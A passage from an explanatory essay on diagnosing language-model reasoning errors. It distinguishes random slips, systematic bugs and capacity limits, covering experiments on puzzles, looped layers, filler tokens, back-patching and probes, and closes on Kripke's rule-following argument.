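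The runs have to include some random sampling, because at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a repeated run normally reproduces any mistake, whatever its cause. Serval confirmed this by running the same records several times. The number of errors was identical when the model started afresh each time, and differed by at most one otherwise.

Shojaee and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to answer the objection that random sampling caused the collapse. The model failed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it solved the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time and failed completely only at nine. Random sampling therefore isn't the main cause. But there is only one standard eight-disk puzzle, so the temperature-zero result amounts to little more than a single attempt.

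Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, came closest to the right experiment. They supplied the strategy, gave models one position at a time, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. They repeated each step at least 25 times. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini failed at most 8% of the time on any step, even with 12 disks. These errors look like slips because they were rare and evenly spread across steps.

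The results were different for Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides. Most steps almost never failed, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time in the larger puzzles. The wrong answers were also similar. On one hard step with 13 checkers of each color, 100 runs of GPT-5.2 produced only two boards, one 78 times and the other 22. GPT-5.2 typically added a checker to a long block of the same color, while o4-mini tended to leave one out.

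These errors are systematic, and they resemble the trouble transformers have copying repeated tokens. Hanoi disks have different numbers, which may be why the models rarely miscopied them. But a simple limit on board size can't be the whole explanation. With 15 checkers of each color, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two or three steps earlier and wrote several moves in a row.

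Voting separates the two kinds of error in a practical way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, also gave each Hanoi move to a separate model call, and took samples until one answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

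At p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million steps. A puzzle with 20 disks has just over a million moves, so the chance of solving it without an error is about 99%. Without voting, it would be practically zero. Meyerson and colleagues' system completed more than a million steps without an error.

But if p is below 0.5, voting makes the result worse. At p = 0.4 and k = 3, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé saw this on the hard checkers steps, where voting could not correct o4-mini's errors with 13 checkers of each color.

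Slips therefore seem to explain most errors on isolated Hanoi moves, but they can't explain the errors on hard checkers steps or self-conditioning. Capacity limits may explain the checkers errors and Serval's late failures to spot duplicates, but nobody has yet shown that more of a particular resource would remove them. Repeated runs alone can't show whether capacity limits are the cause, because errors from a bug would recur just as reliably.

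*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses repeated samples to divide a model's errors into bias, which stays the same between samples, and variance, which changes. It reports that variance makes up a larger share of the errors as the reasoning gets longer, which suggests that long reasoning mainly adds slips. However, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that this measure counts nearly all errors on a question as variance whenever the most common answer is right. A model that gave the right board 78 times and the same wrong board 22 times would appear to have no bias. Counting how often each wrong answer occurs is more informative.

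Even then, the distinction can be hard to draw near a capacity limit. If a long input shrinks the margin between the right token and the most likely wrong one, random sampling will pick the right token on some runs and the wrong one on others. Each error would look like a slip, although a lack of capacity had made it likely, much as in Byrne and Bovair's experiment.

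## Tests that separate a resource failure from a bug

Repeated runs can't tell a bug from a capacity limit, but a series of five tests can, at least in favorable cases. They start with the cheapest:

1. *Repeat the same input*, with some random sampling. Errors that come and go suggest slips.
2. *Write down a wrong rule* that would produce the wrong answers, and use it to predict the answers to new inputs. A rule that also fails on small inputs points to a bug.
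3. *Vary one demand at a time*. For depth, this means lengthening the chain of dependent steps while the input stays the same length. A capacity limit should show up as a failure point.
4. *Add one resource and leave the weights alone*. If that resource was the limit, the failure point should move by a predictable amount.
5. *Look inside the network* for the correct intermediate values, and find where the correct answer loses its margin over its rivals.

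### The tests on the three adders

The slipping, buggy and limited adders respond as follows.

| Test | Slipping adder | Buggy adder | Limited adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 99995 + 7 twenty times | Right about 19 times | 99992 every time | 2 every time |
| Predict new errors from a rule | No rule works | "Never carry" predicts 74 for 48 + 36 | "A carry stops after four columns" predicts 900002 for 999995 + 7 |
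| Use ten-digit sums in which a carry crosses 0, 3, 4 or 8 nines | 99%, 96%, 95% and 91% right | Always wrong | Right for 0 and 3, wrong for 4 and 8 |
| Add a round | No change | No change | Fails from eight nines instead of four |
| Inspect the carries | Correct up to the dropped one, which varies | No carries at all | Correct in the first four columns, undecided in the fifth |

A wrong rule predicts the limited adder's errors perfectly, so passing the second test does not prove that a system has a bug. The first three tests can't distinguish this adder from the earlier section's network, which learned to check only four columns.

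The extra round can separate a resource failure from a bug. It should move the limited adder's failure point from four nines to eight, while the four-column network should still fail at four. The size of the shift matters because an added resource can raise accuracy for other reasons. A few more correct answers at every size would not fit the prediction.

### What can go wrong in the cheaper tests

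Near a capacity limit, random sampling can make errors look like slips, so it helps to test inputs of several sizes and run each one more than once. Slips become more common gradually as inputs grow, whereas errors caused by the limit should go from rare to nearly certain over a short range of sizes.

Several wrong rules may fit the same errors, as the teachers who played BUGGY discovered, so the new inputs should make the rival rules give different wrong answers. Failing to find a rule is weak evidence against a bug, because the system may be following a rule nobody has thought of. A system can also make predictable errors when it runs out of capacity and falls back on a default. The limited adder defaults to "no carry", and a language model might default to a round number.

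Changing one demand at a time is difficult because a longer chain of facts usually makes the prompt longer, which also dilutes attention and may require more precision. To isolate the effect of following more links, an experimenter can put six-link chains in every prompt and vary only how many links the model must follow to answer the question. To isolate dilution, the experimenter can keep the question at three links and add irrelevant text.

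*ImplicitHop* (2026) shows why the unit for measuring demand must also be chosen carefully. It tested whether DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models could follow chains of facts without written reasoning. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains, all three models were at least 94% accurate on chains of up to three links. At six links, Kimi scored 29% and the other two were at chance. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, accuracy was 37–64% at two links and at most 12% at four or more, although the models knew every fact.

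The layers needed to follow a three-link chain therefore depend on whether the model recalls the facts or finds them in the prompt. Recall may take more layers, or it may work only in certain layers. With real names in the prompt, accuracy at six links rose to 36–71%, perhaps because the models could partly rely on remembered associations. Invented names are a stricter test of whether a model can follow the chain.

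### Adding depth with looped layers

An experimenter can add depth to a looped network without changing its weights. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) tested Ouro, a family of language models that run every token through all their layers four times and can produce an answer after any loop. In each prompt, they listed eight facts, such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", and asked what color was in Bob's box.

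The 1.4-billion-parameter model picked the right one of four colors 58.3% of the time after one loop and 93.8% after three. The 2.6-billion-parameter model improved from 65.3% to 99.5%. Both models answered at least 95.5% of one-fact questions correctly after one loop, so the extra loops mainly helped them combine facts.

This result fits a shortage of depth, but Ouro's training used all four loops, so stopping after one removes computation the model has learned to rely on. The result shows that one loop is often too few for this task, but it can't explain errors that remain after four.

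Running the network for more loops than it was trained with would be a stronger test, but the later loops may receive vectors unlike any from training. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) examined eight looped models and found that their answers settle early and that more loops do not always help.

Comparing networks at the same number of loops can also mislead. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) trained three kinds of network that apply 24 layers per token: six layers four times, twelve layers twice, or 24 layers once. With 32 loops at test time, their accuracy on one task was 0.907, 0.838 and 0.490. But 32 loops is eight times the number used in training for the first network and 32 times for the last. When each network ran for eight times its own training number, they scored 0.907, 0.918 and 0.828, and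 the differences were too small to detect with six training runs each. On a task that required following links, the first network was still ahead.

One loop does not always correspond to one step. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied small networks that repeatedly apply a rearrangement. Most took about one step per loop when they had enough loops and packed several steps into each loop when they had too few. The investigator therefore has to measure how many steps a given network takes per loop before predicting where the failure point should move.

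The same study trained ordinary networks that matched the looped ones in depth but did not share weights between layers. They had eight times as many parameters, yet failed under the training that worked for the looped networks. They succeeded with a lower learning rate or with supervision of their intermediate layers, which shows that they had enough layers. Someone who saw only the failures could easily have blamed depth.

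Some looped models determine their own number of loops. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) fixes that number instead, so it can measure whether the layers can carry out another step, separately from whether the model would have stopped at the right time. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) also fixes the number of loops for every token.

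### Looping a model that was trained without loops

Most language models have no loop, but researchers can still rerun some of their layers. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains from doing this with frozen weights. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) reran 9 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and found no significant gain. Accuracy went from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) mentions two other projects that found no benefit from adding loops to conventionally trained models.

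If extra passes through the same layers don't help, that is weak evidence about whether the model lacked depth. Each layer has learned to process the output of the layer before it, not its own, so the layers may be unable to use the extra passes. The limited adder can use a third round only because each round repeats the same operation on the same kind of record.

When a loop improves accuracy, the model may have been short of written steps rather than depth, so the test needs a control for the token limit. Sukthanker and Cameron also trained models of 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters with a loop and compared each with an identically trained model without one. Only the smallest benefited, averaging 48.3% across two mathematics benchmarks with the loop and 44.2% without it. Some of that gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have run into the token limit. A simple rule that ended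 the reasoning shortly before the limit raised the unlooped model to about 54%, a larger gain than the loop gave. When both models used the rule, the looped one still led by 57.3% to 54.8% with equal compute.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, give a model more positions to compute with before it answers. They carry no information about the problem. They also add no depth, because each one passes through the same layers as every other token and its content does not depend on the calculation.

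In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler between the question and the answer. The table shows accuracy without filler and with a helpful amount of it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall two facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a name that the model must first recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

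The gain on equations is informative because each equation depends on an earlier one. Filler adds no depth, so any problem that a model can solve only when given filler must fit within its existing layers. Something other than depth limited the model without filler, perhaps the amount of work it can do at a single position.

To check that the filler positions take part in the calculation, Brauer and colleagues replaced the keys and values stored there with those from a related question. In one addition task with 100 dots, the related question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the model gave that answer about 13% of the time.

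The effect varies widely across models and tasks. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition. *Think Fast* (2026) gave models up to 1,000 counting tokens and found practically no effect on average across its benchmarks. However, repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also found that repetition helps when models don't reason in writing, with 47 wins and no losses in 70 tests. But repeating a prompt adds positions and also changes what the facts can attend to. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so facts that come before the question can't attend to it. In the second copy, they can attend to the question in the first copy. Since repetition helped some models in *Think Fast* and filler did not, better access to information seems a more likely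 cause there than extra positions.

### When the added resource brings a new procedure

The main confound in these tests is that a change meant to add a resource may also replace the procedure. This is clearest with chain of thought. Suppose one network never carries when it answers in one pass, but has learned the school method from worked examples. A second network knows how to carry but lacks the depth to do it across every column in one pass. Both will get 99995 + 7 right when asked to write out each column, so the improvement can't show whether a network's one-pass failure came from a bug or from too little depth.

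Brauer and colleagues compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's output step to its internal vectors to show which token each vector makes most likely. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another through the layers at the answer position. With 25 dots as filler, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread over the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler thus seems to give the ordinary one-pass calculation more positions to use, while writing organizes the work differently.

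Small inputs offer a simple check, because more resources should change the input size at which the model starts to fail, but not its answers to easy problems. Suppose the network that never carries answers 12 for 15 + 7, and writing out the steps changes its answer to 22. The written steps have changed the procedure, because no plausible shortage of layers would affect a sum that small. New prompts need the same check, including those that impose an algorithm on the model.

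### Moving a late result to an earlier layer

Back-patching gives part of a calculation more layers without the model writing anything down. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Hopping Too Late* for prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, a model has to get from the song to John Lennon (the bridge entity), then from him to Yoko Ono.

One study examined two-step questions, such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is, that a model got wrong even though it could state each fact separately. The study excluded questions that the model could answer from a fragment such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because it might not need two steps for those. The hypothesis was that a model stores facts in particular layers, so if it identifies Lennon too late, the layers that could supply his wife's name have already run.

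To test this, Biran and colleagues recorded the vector at one position in a late layer, then reran the prompt with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The rest of the network ran as usual, so the late result passed through some layers a second time. They tried this at the end of the first step (the token "Imagine") and at the last token of the question.

| Model | Failed questions | Rescued from the end of the first step | Rescued from the last token |
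|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

These figures are upper limits, because a question counted as rescued if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has up to 496 such pairs, and some may succeed by luck. The evidence on timing is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average in questions the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 in those it got wrong. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it became readable slightly earlier in the questions they got wrong.

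Later studies suggest that the failures have several causes. *CaKE* (2025) separated cases where a model fails on one question from cases where it fails on every question that leads through the same bridge entity. Back-patching worked better for the isolated failures. *CaKE* attributes these failures to a weak signal that the patch strengthens. For the consistent failures, copying information from the end of the first step to the last token usually worked better.

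*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether models resolve longer chains one step at a time. In four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the last token from about layer 4 on average, before the first bridge entity was readable at the subject (about layer 6). A model might instead recall many related facts at once and then select among them. If so, a back-patch could help by strengthening a weak memory. Liu and colleagues did not find this reversed order in two-step questions, so Biran and colleagues' account may still hold for those.

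Mu and Wang ran a better-controlled version in Ouro. They took the attention queries computed at the last token in loop 3 and inserted them at the same places in loop 1, leaving the keys and values at all earlier positions unchanged. They fixed this choice in advance instead of searching for the best pair of layers. As a control, they inserted queries from a different question.

Among questions that the model got wrong after loop 1 and right after loop 3, the late queries corrected 90% of the answers in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one. Queries from a different question corrected 24% and 21%, about the same as guessing. The median margin of the correct color rose from −0.47 to 0.30 in the smaller model and from −0.62 to 2.03 in the larger.

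Mu and Wang then tested what the queries carry with an experiment in which each explanation predicts a different answer. They inserted the late queries from a prompt in which Bob has one box into a prompt in which he has another. If the queries carried the answer, the model should name the color from the first prompt. If they carried the box's identity, the model should look up the first prompt's box in the second prompt and name the color given there.

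The larger model followed the box 48% of the time and copied the finished answer 8% of the time. In another 35% of cases, it gave the color on the line where the first prompt's answer had been. So the late queries often carry a usable intermediate result, but partly as a location.

The effect was much weaker on natural questions. There, the larger model's own late queries corrected 34% of failures, compared with 19% for queries from other questions, and the smaller model showed no clear benefit. A similar transfer between layers barely helped two ordinary models without loops. *Back Attention* (2025) builds on this idea by adding a component that lets lower layers read from higher ones. That component has its own trained weights, so adding it no longer tests the original network.

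### Correct values behind wrong answers

A network can contain the correct answer and still give a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the hundreds digit of the correct sum from the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B just before it answered three-digit sums. In the deepest layers, the best probes were right more than 90% of the time. The model answered half of the sums wrongly, so these probes must have found the correct digit for roughly 80% or more of the sums it got wrong.

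A probe might do the addition itself, in which case its success wouldn't show that the model had computed the sum. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88–100% accuracy. Probes for the sum reached high accuracy only in much deeper layers, so having the digits was not enough for a probe to work out the sum. They concluded that the vectors probably contain partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes clean up. Other probes predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether the model's answer would be wrong.

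This locates the error near the end of the calculation, where the correct digit is present but the model outputs a different one. A slip, a late bug or a lack of precision could each produce this result, so it doesn't identify the cause. Sun and colleagues also used the probes to flag errors in written solutions to word problems and told the model to redo those steps. At best, this corrected 11.8% of 178 errors. Independent slips should usually disappear on a second attempt, although the first wrong answer was still in the prompt and may have influenced the second.

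The competing answer can be an intermediate result. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes failed two-step questions in which the bridge entity, the answer to the first step, outweighs the final answer. For the question about *Imagine*, the model would answer "John Lennon". An investigator who records only that the answer was wrong would miss this clue that the first step had worked.

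In other cases, the right value appears too late for the process that needs it. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on incorrect solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four could calculate 5 + 8 correctly in these prompts, but they had great difficulty spotting the error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B was right on only about 12% of the test pairs.

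The models mostly relied on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that check whether the two written numbers match. The correct sum became readable only in higher layers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues took a vector from layer 22 and added it to layer 1 at a neighboring position, Qwen's accuracy rose by around 81 percentage points.

The rule "accept the solution if the two numbers match" is a bug by the second test, because it is wrong and fails on the smallest sums. Under this rule, the models would accept 16 and 16 and object to 13 and 16. The failure also looks like a shortage of depth, since an early layer needed a result that only a late one had. A successful patch therefore shows that the network can use a value received early enough, but not that it would have used the value correctly with more layers.

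### When there may be no algorithm to cut short

All five tests assume that a model follows either one correct procedure or one wrong rule. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found neither in the arithmetic of Llama3-8B and three other models. They traced the calculation to individual neurons in the feed-forward layers that follow attention. In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The correct answer gets the highest score because many of these rough contributions add to it.

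Nikankin and colleagues found a set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. Within the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, and they matched 91% of these to a simple pattern. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where that pattern applies, and lowered it less on other problems.

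In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more of these neurons applied to the problems that the model got wrong, so the failures did not come from too few neurons applying. However, their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on those problems, which gave that answer a smaller advantage over the other answers.

Such a system could give confusing results on the five tests. Its errors would recur, but no short rule would predict them. The correct answer would score only slightly below the chosen one, as it might under a capacity limit. But more layers or bits would not complete the calculation, because the network is not running an algorithm that was cut short.

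It is unclear how widely this applies. Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it cannot simply line up the digits as in school addition. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, whose errors fitted a method that looks one column ahead, both read numbers this way.

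## Is a cut-off algorithm still the correct algorithm?

The limited adder gives 2 for 99995 + 7 because it runs out of rounds. But we can also describe it as correctly computing a different function, addition in which a carry is dropped after four columns. Under that description, 2 is the right answer. Both descriptions fit every answer the adder could give, so "capacity-limited execution" might just be a charitable way to describe a wrong program.

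### Plus and quus

The best-known version of this problem comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and now answers 125 to 68 + 57. A skeptic objects that the answer should be 5, because the person has always used "plus" for a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

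Every sum the person has done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The skeptic asks what fact made "plus" mean addition all along. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, the skeptic does not doubt the person's memory or arithmetic.

A natural answer is that the person was disposed to give the sum, even for numbers that had not come up yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems that Kripke raised for this answer:

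- *Finitude.* Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. A person's dispositions therefore also fit a revised quus that departs from addition only for numbers that large.
- *Error.* Someone who always forgets to carry is disposed to answer 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions fix the meaning, this person means some other function by "plus", and 28 is correct.
- *Normativity.* Dispositions determine what a person will answer, whereas meaning addition determines what the person should answer.

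The limited adder raises the problem of finitude, and the adder that never carries raises the problem of error.

### Idealizing away the limits

Kripke rejected the reply that the person would give the sum of any two numbers if they had enough memory and time. If this just means giving the person a bigger brain, nobody knows what would happen. The person might go insane, or start following a rule like quus. If we add that the person would still carry out an intention to add, we have assumed the fact we were looking for.

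Kripke applied the argument to machines in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes from a transcript. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length, because it only has to store one carry as it moves from column to column. No such machine can multiply every pair of numbers, and every real machine eventually breaks down. The behavior of a calculator that multiplies therefore also fits "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise.

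A machine malfunctions only relative to the program it is supposed to run, so saying that the calculator would always multiply if it never malfunctioned assumes that it is supposed to multiply. A zero that would be a malfunction in a multiplier is the correct output of a nultiplier. Engineers decide which program the machines they design are supposed to run, but if a machine fell from the sky, nothing in its physics would determine this. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, argues that this threatens even the ordinary definition of a computer.

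A trained network falls somewhere between the two. Its developers choose the task, so if they choose addition, 2 is the wrong answer to 99995 + 7. But they don't write the procedure, so we can't tell from their intentions whether the weights contain a full addition algorithm that gets cut short or a rule that covers only some carries.

### Replies to Kripke

Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that even ordinary dispositions have no limit. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although nobody could get it there before it decayed. Similarly, a person might have a disposition to add numbers too large to add in practice. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would still be an ordinary glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe. Anyone with such a brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean everyone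 has the potential to be world champion.

Other philosophers look at the steps instead of the whole sum. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, describes Jared Warren's recent version of this approach. In Warren's view, a person who can do each column of a gigantic sum, but won't live long enough to do them all, still has a "composite" disposition to give the answer those steps would produce. Guardo objects that such theories cannot justify letting only some dispositions determine what a person means.

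In *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, Podlaskowski (2012) points out that the person must also take the steps in the right order, and that nobody could keep their place over an enormous number of columns. Imagining a person with unlimited memory does not help, because there are many ways to imagine such a person, and to choose the one who adds, we must already assume that the real person meant addition. Podlaskowski proposes ignoring the traits that limit the person without inventing new traits.

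David Lewis argued that addition is a more natural function than quus, which has an exception built into it. Boghossian doubts that naturalness applies to mathematical functions. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a minor elaboration of the standard account of physical computation avoids Kripke's objections without circularity. The dispute continues in *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026), which again argues that physical properties alone cannot make a thing follow a mathematical rule.

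The idea of capacity-limited execution does not depend on which side of this debate is right. The appeal to small steps works better for the limited adder than for people, because an engineer can actually add a third round, and the adder then gets 99995 + 7 right. A fixed rule that a carry stops after four columns would not predict that change.

The new machine could also be described as perfectly computing yet another function, in which a carry stops propagating after eight columns. But this description requires a new function for every number of rounds, while we can predict all of those functions in advance from a single algorithm. A general rule that a carry stops propagating after 2ʳ columns when there are r rounds would also cover every case, but it would describe the same thing as the cut-off algorithm.

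Kripke's argument does limit what one can claim, because no experiment can rule out a rule that differs from addition only on inputs larger than any tested. An execution is also capacity-limited only relative to a particular algorithm and resource, but that relative description is enough to predict what a given change will fix.

### What stops every error from being excused

The opposite worry is that the category is too easy to apply. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger never borrows. Someone could claim that the child knows how to subtract but has a "borrowing capacity" of zero, and a similar excuse would turn any bug into a capacity limit. Three conditions block this move:

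1. *One can measure the resource without looking at the errors.* Rounds, layers and bits meet this condition, but the only evidence of a borrowing capacity is that the child doesn't borrow.
2. *One limit explains many inputs.* The two-round limit accounts for all of the limited adder's errors. If every wrong answer needs its own limit, the limits explain nothing.
3. *More of the resource extends success through the same internal steps.* The change must not bring in new information about the task. A third round meets this condition, but extending a table of sums does not, because someone has to supply the new sums.

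The attempts to loop ordinary models showed that the third condition is hard to test when the limited resource is depth and the network was trained without loops. In those cases researchers have to rely on weaker evidence, and some cases will remain undecided.

### A network that looks two columns ahead

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and write the answer from left to right. It did well on most sums, including 45 + 55 = 100, in which the carry from the units passes through one column that adds up to 9. But it did badly on sums such as 445 + 555 = 1000, in which the carry passes through two such columns, even though Quirke and Barez had made these sums more common in the training data.

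They then worked out how the network produces a digit in the middle of the answer. It uses three attention heads:

- One head adds the two digits in the column itself.
- Another checks the next column to the right, which may add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
- The last head checks whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more.

The small network that follows attention combines these results. Quirke and Barez suggest that it has memorized the right digit for all 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, though they did not test this. They tested the heads by replacing each one's output with its average. On sums that need no carries, doing this to the head that adds the digits raised the loss, a measure of error, from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing it to either of the other two heads raised the loss only to 0.08.

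Quirke and Barez also wrote the method out as pseudocode, which gives 0 for 445 + 555. To find the thousands digit, it checks the hundreds and the tens, which each add up to 9. It doesn't check the units, so it misses the carry.

This resembles a correct algorithm that stops too early. A column receives a carry if the column to its right adds up to 10 or more, or if that column adds up to 9 and receives a carry itself. Applying this rule repeatedly gives the right answer for any sum, but the network in effect applies it only twice. Quirke and Barez assume that such a small model lacks the time and computing resources to do more.

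Other evidence favors calling the failure a bug. Each check has its own head with its own weights, and they found nothing in the network that would make a third check if there were room for one. When they trained a network with four heads, two heads looked at the same columns, so the extra head did not look further ahead. Another one-layer network, trained with a different random seed, training method and answer format, had the same weakness.

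In principle, one layer is also enough for longer carries. To decide whether 445 + 555 sends a carry into the thousands, a head could weight the hundreds, tens and units in the ratio 100 : 10 : 1. The column totals of 9, 9 and 10 then give a weighted sum of 1,000, which means a carry, while 444 + 555 gives only 999. Each extra column needs about ten times the precision, but 32-bit numbers are precise enough for five digits.

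The two-column rule also loses little accuracy. With random digits, it misses a carry in at most about one column in 200, so a network gains very little on ordinary sums by learning to use more columns. The network therefore most likely learned a fixed rule that covers two columns.

Other networks might have a method that could continue. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), which builds on this work, describes an algorithm that labels each column as definitely, possibly or definitely not producing a carry, and resolves the uncertain ones. The limited adder keeps the same three kinds of record. Applying the third condition to such a network requires identifying its steps. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) shows that this is possible in small models. In two-layer networks, the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second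 determines which columns receive a carry and adds it.

### Language models that look one column ahead

The language models that Baeumel and colleagues studied seem to use only the next column when they write the first digit of a sum. Sums of several numbers are a harder test of this idea because a column can receive a carry larger than 1. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28. A carry of 2 from the units raises the total to 30, so the hundreds receive a carry of 3. A model that uses only the tens digits cannot determine whether that carry is 2 or 3.

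With four numbers, the tens digits can have 37 different totals, and 9 of these leave the carry uncertain. Baeumel and colleagues again treated all totals as equally likely and calculated that a guesser should get 87.8% of first digits right. But with random digits, the uncertain totals come up 30% of the time, so a guesser should get 85% right. The accuracy of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B followed the predicted decline as the count of numbers rose from 2 to 11, although both did somewhat worse than predicted with 8 or more.

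Llama-3-8B, which writes up to three digits as a single token, provides better evidence about the cause. Just before it answered a three-digit sum, probes could read all three digits of the result from its internal vectors. In six-digit sums, it writes the upper three digits first, so it has to predict any carry from the lower three. It did this well when the carry began in the hundreds column, but its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when the carry began in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634.

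The first condition does not hold, because the limit of "one column ahead" describes the models' behavior and is not a resource that can be counted in advance. The second condition holds, because the same limit explains errors in three models that split numbers into tokens in two ways. Baeumel and colleagues did not test the third condition, and they leave open whether larger models look further ahead.

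Llama can work out several digits of a result in one pass when it has to write them together, which suggests that a shortage of layers isn't the cause. The evidence therefore favors a bug, in which the model has learned a rule that uses only the next column. A capacity limit is still possible, because a six-digit sum requires more work in the same pass.

### How a shortage could produce a bug

A capacity limit during training may also leave a network with a wrong rule. If the network is too small to carry out the correct procedure, training still adjusts its weights to reduce the error, and the best available rule may be a shortcut. Repair theory similarly describes how children improvise a patch when they get stuck on a problem. But a child may drop the patch on the next problem, while the network's rule stays in its weights until someone retrains it.

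An experiment from March 2026 looks like an example. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on recursive majority. This task splits a row of bits into groups of three, replaces each group with its majority bit, and repeats the process on the results until one bit remains. For example, 110 110 000 becomes 110 and then 1, although most of the nine bits are 0. The order matters, because the same bits arranged as 111 100 000 become 100 and then 0.

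The researchers trained a new network for each number of levels and tested it on inputs the same size as its training inputs, so longer test inputs can't explain the errors. They compared each one with a simple network that received only the proportion of 1s. In another experiment, they marked the end of each group in the input and also trained the transformer to give the majority at each mark.

| Levels | Bits | Transformer | Proportion of 1s only | Transformer trained on every group |
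|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 79.7% | 80.0% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 81 | 75.8% | 75.7% | 99.36% |
| 5 | 243 | 70.7% | 70.6% | 77.2% |
| 6 | 729 | 68.4% | 68.3% | 68.7% |

The ordinary transformer did no better than the network that saw only the proportion of 1s. Shuffling the bits changed the transformer's accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, so it had learned a shortcut that ignores order. Its accuracy fell as the input grew, as it might under a capacity limit, but the transformer seems to have followed the same wrong rule at every size.

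The ordinary transformer took the shortcut at three and four levels because it lacked a training signal for the intermediate steps, not because it lacked capacity. The same four-layer design solved these problems almost perfectly when its training included the answer for every group. Marking the groups without giving those answers made no difference.

Too little depth may have contributed to the failure at five levels. Four layers were enough for four levels but not for five, as expected if each layer handles one level. The transformer trained on every group also got 98.7% of the group majorities right, missing only one or two of the 121 in each input, so its errors could all lie near the last level. But Liu and colleagues did not try a fifth layer, and a single layer might be able to handle more than one level. The circuit theorems don't settle the question either, because nobody has proved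 that recursive majority lies outside TC0.

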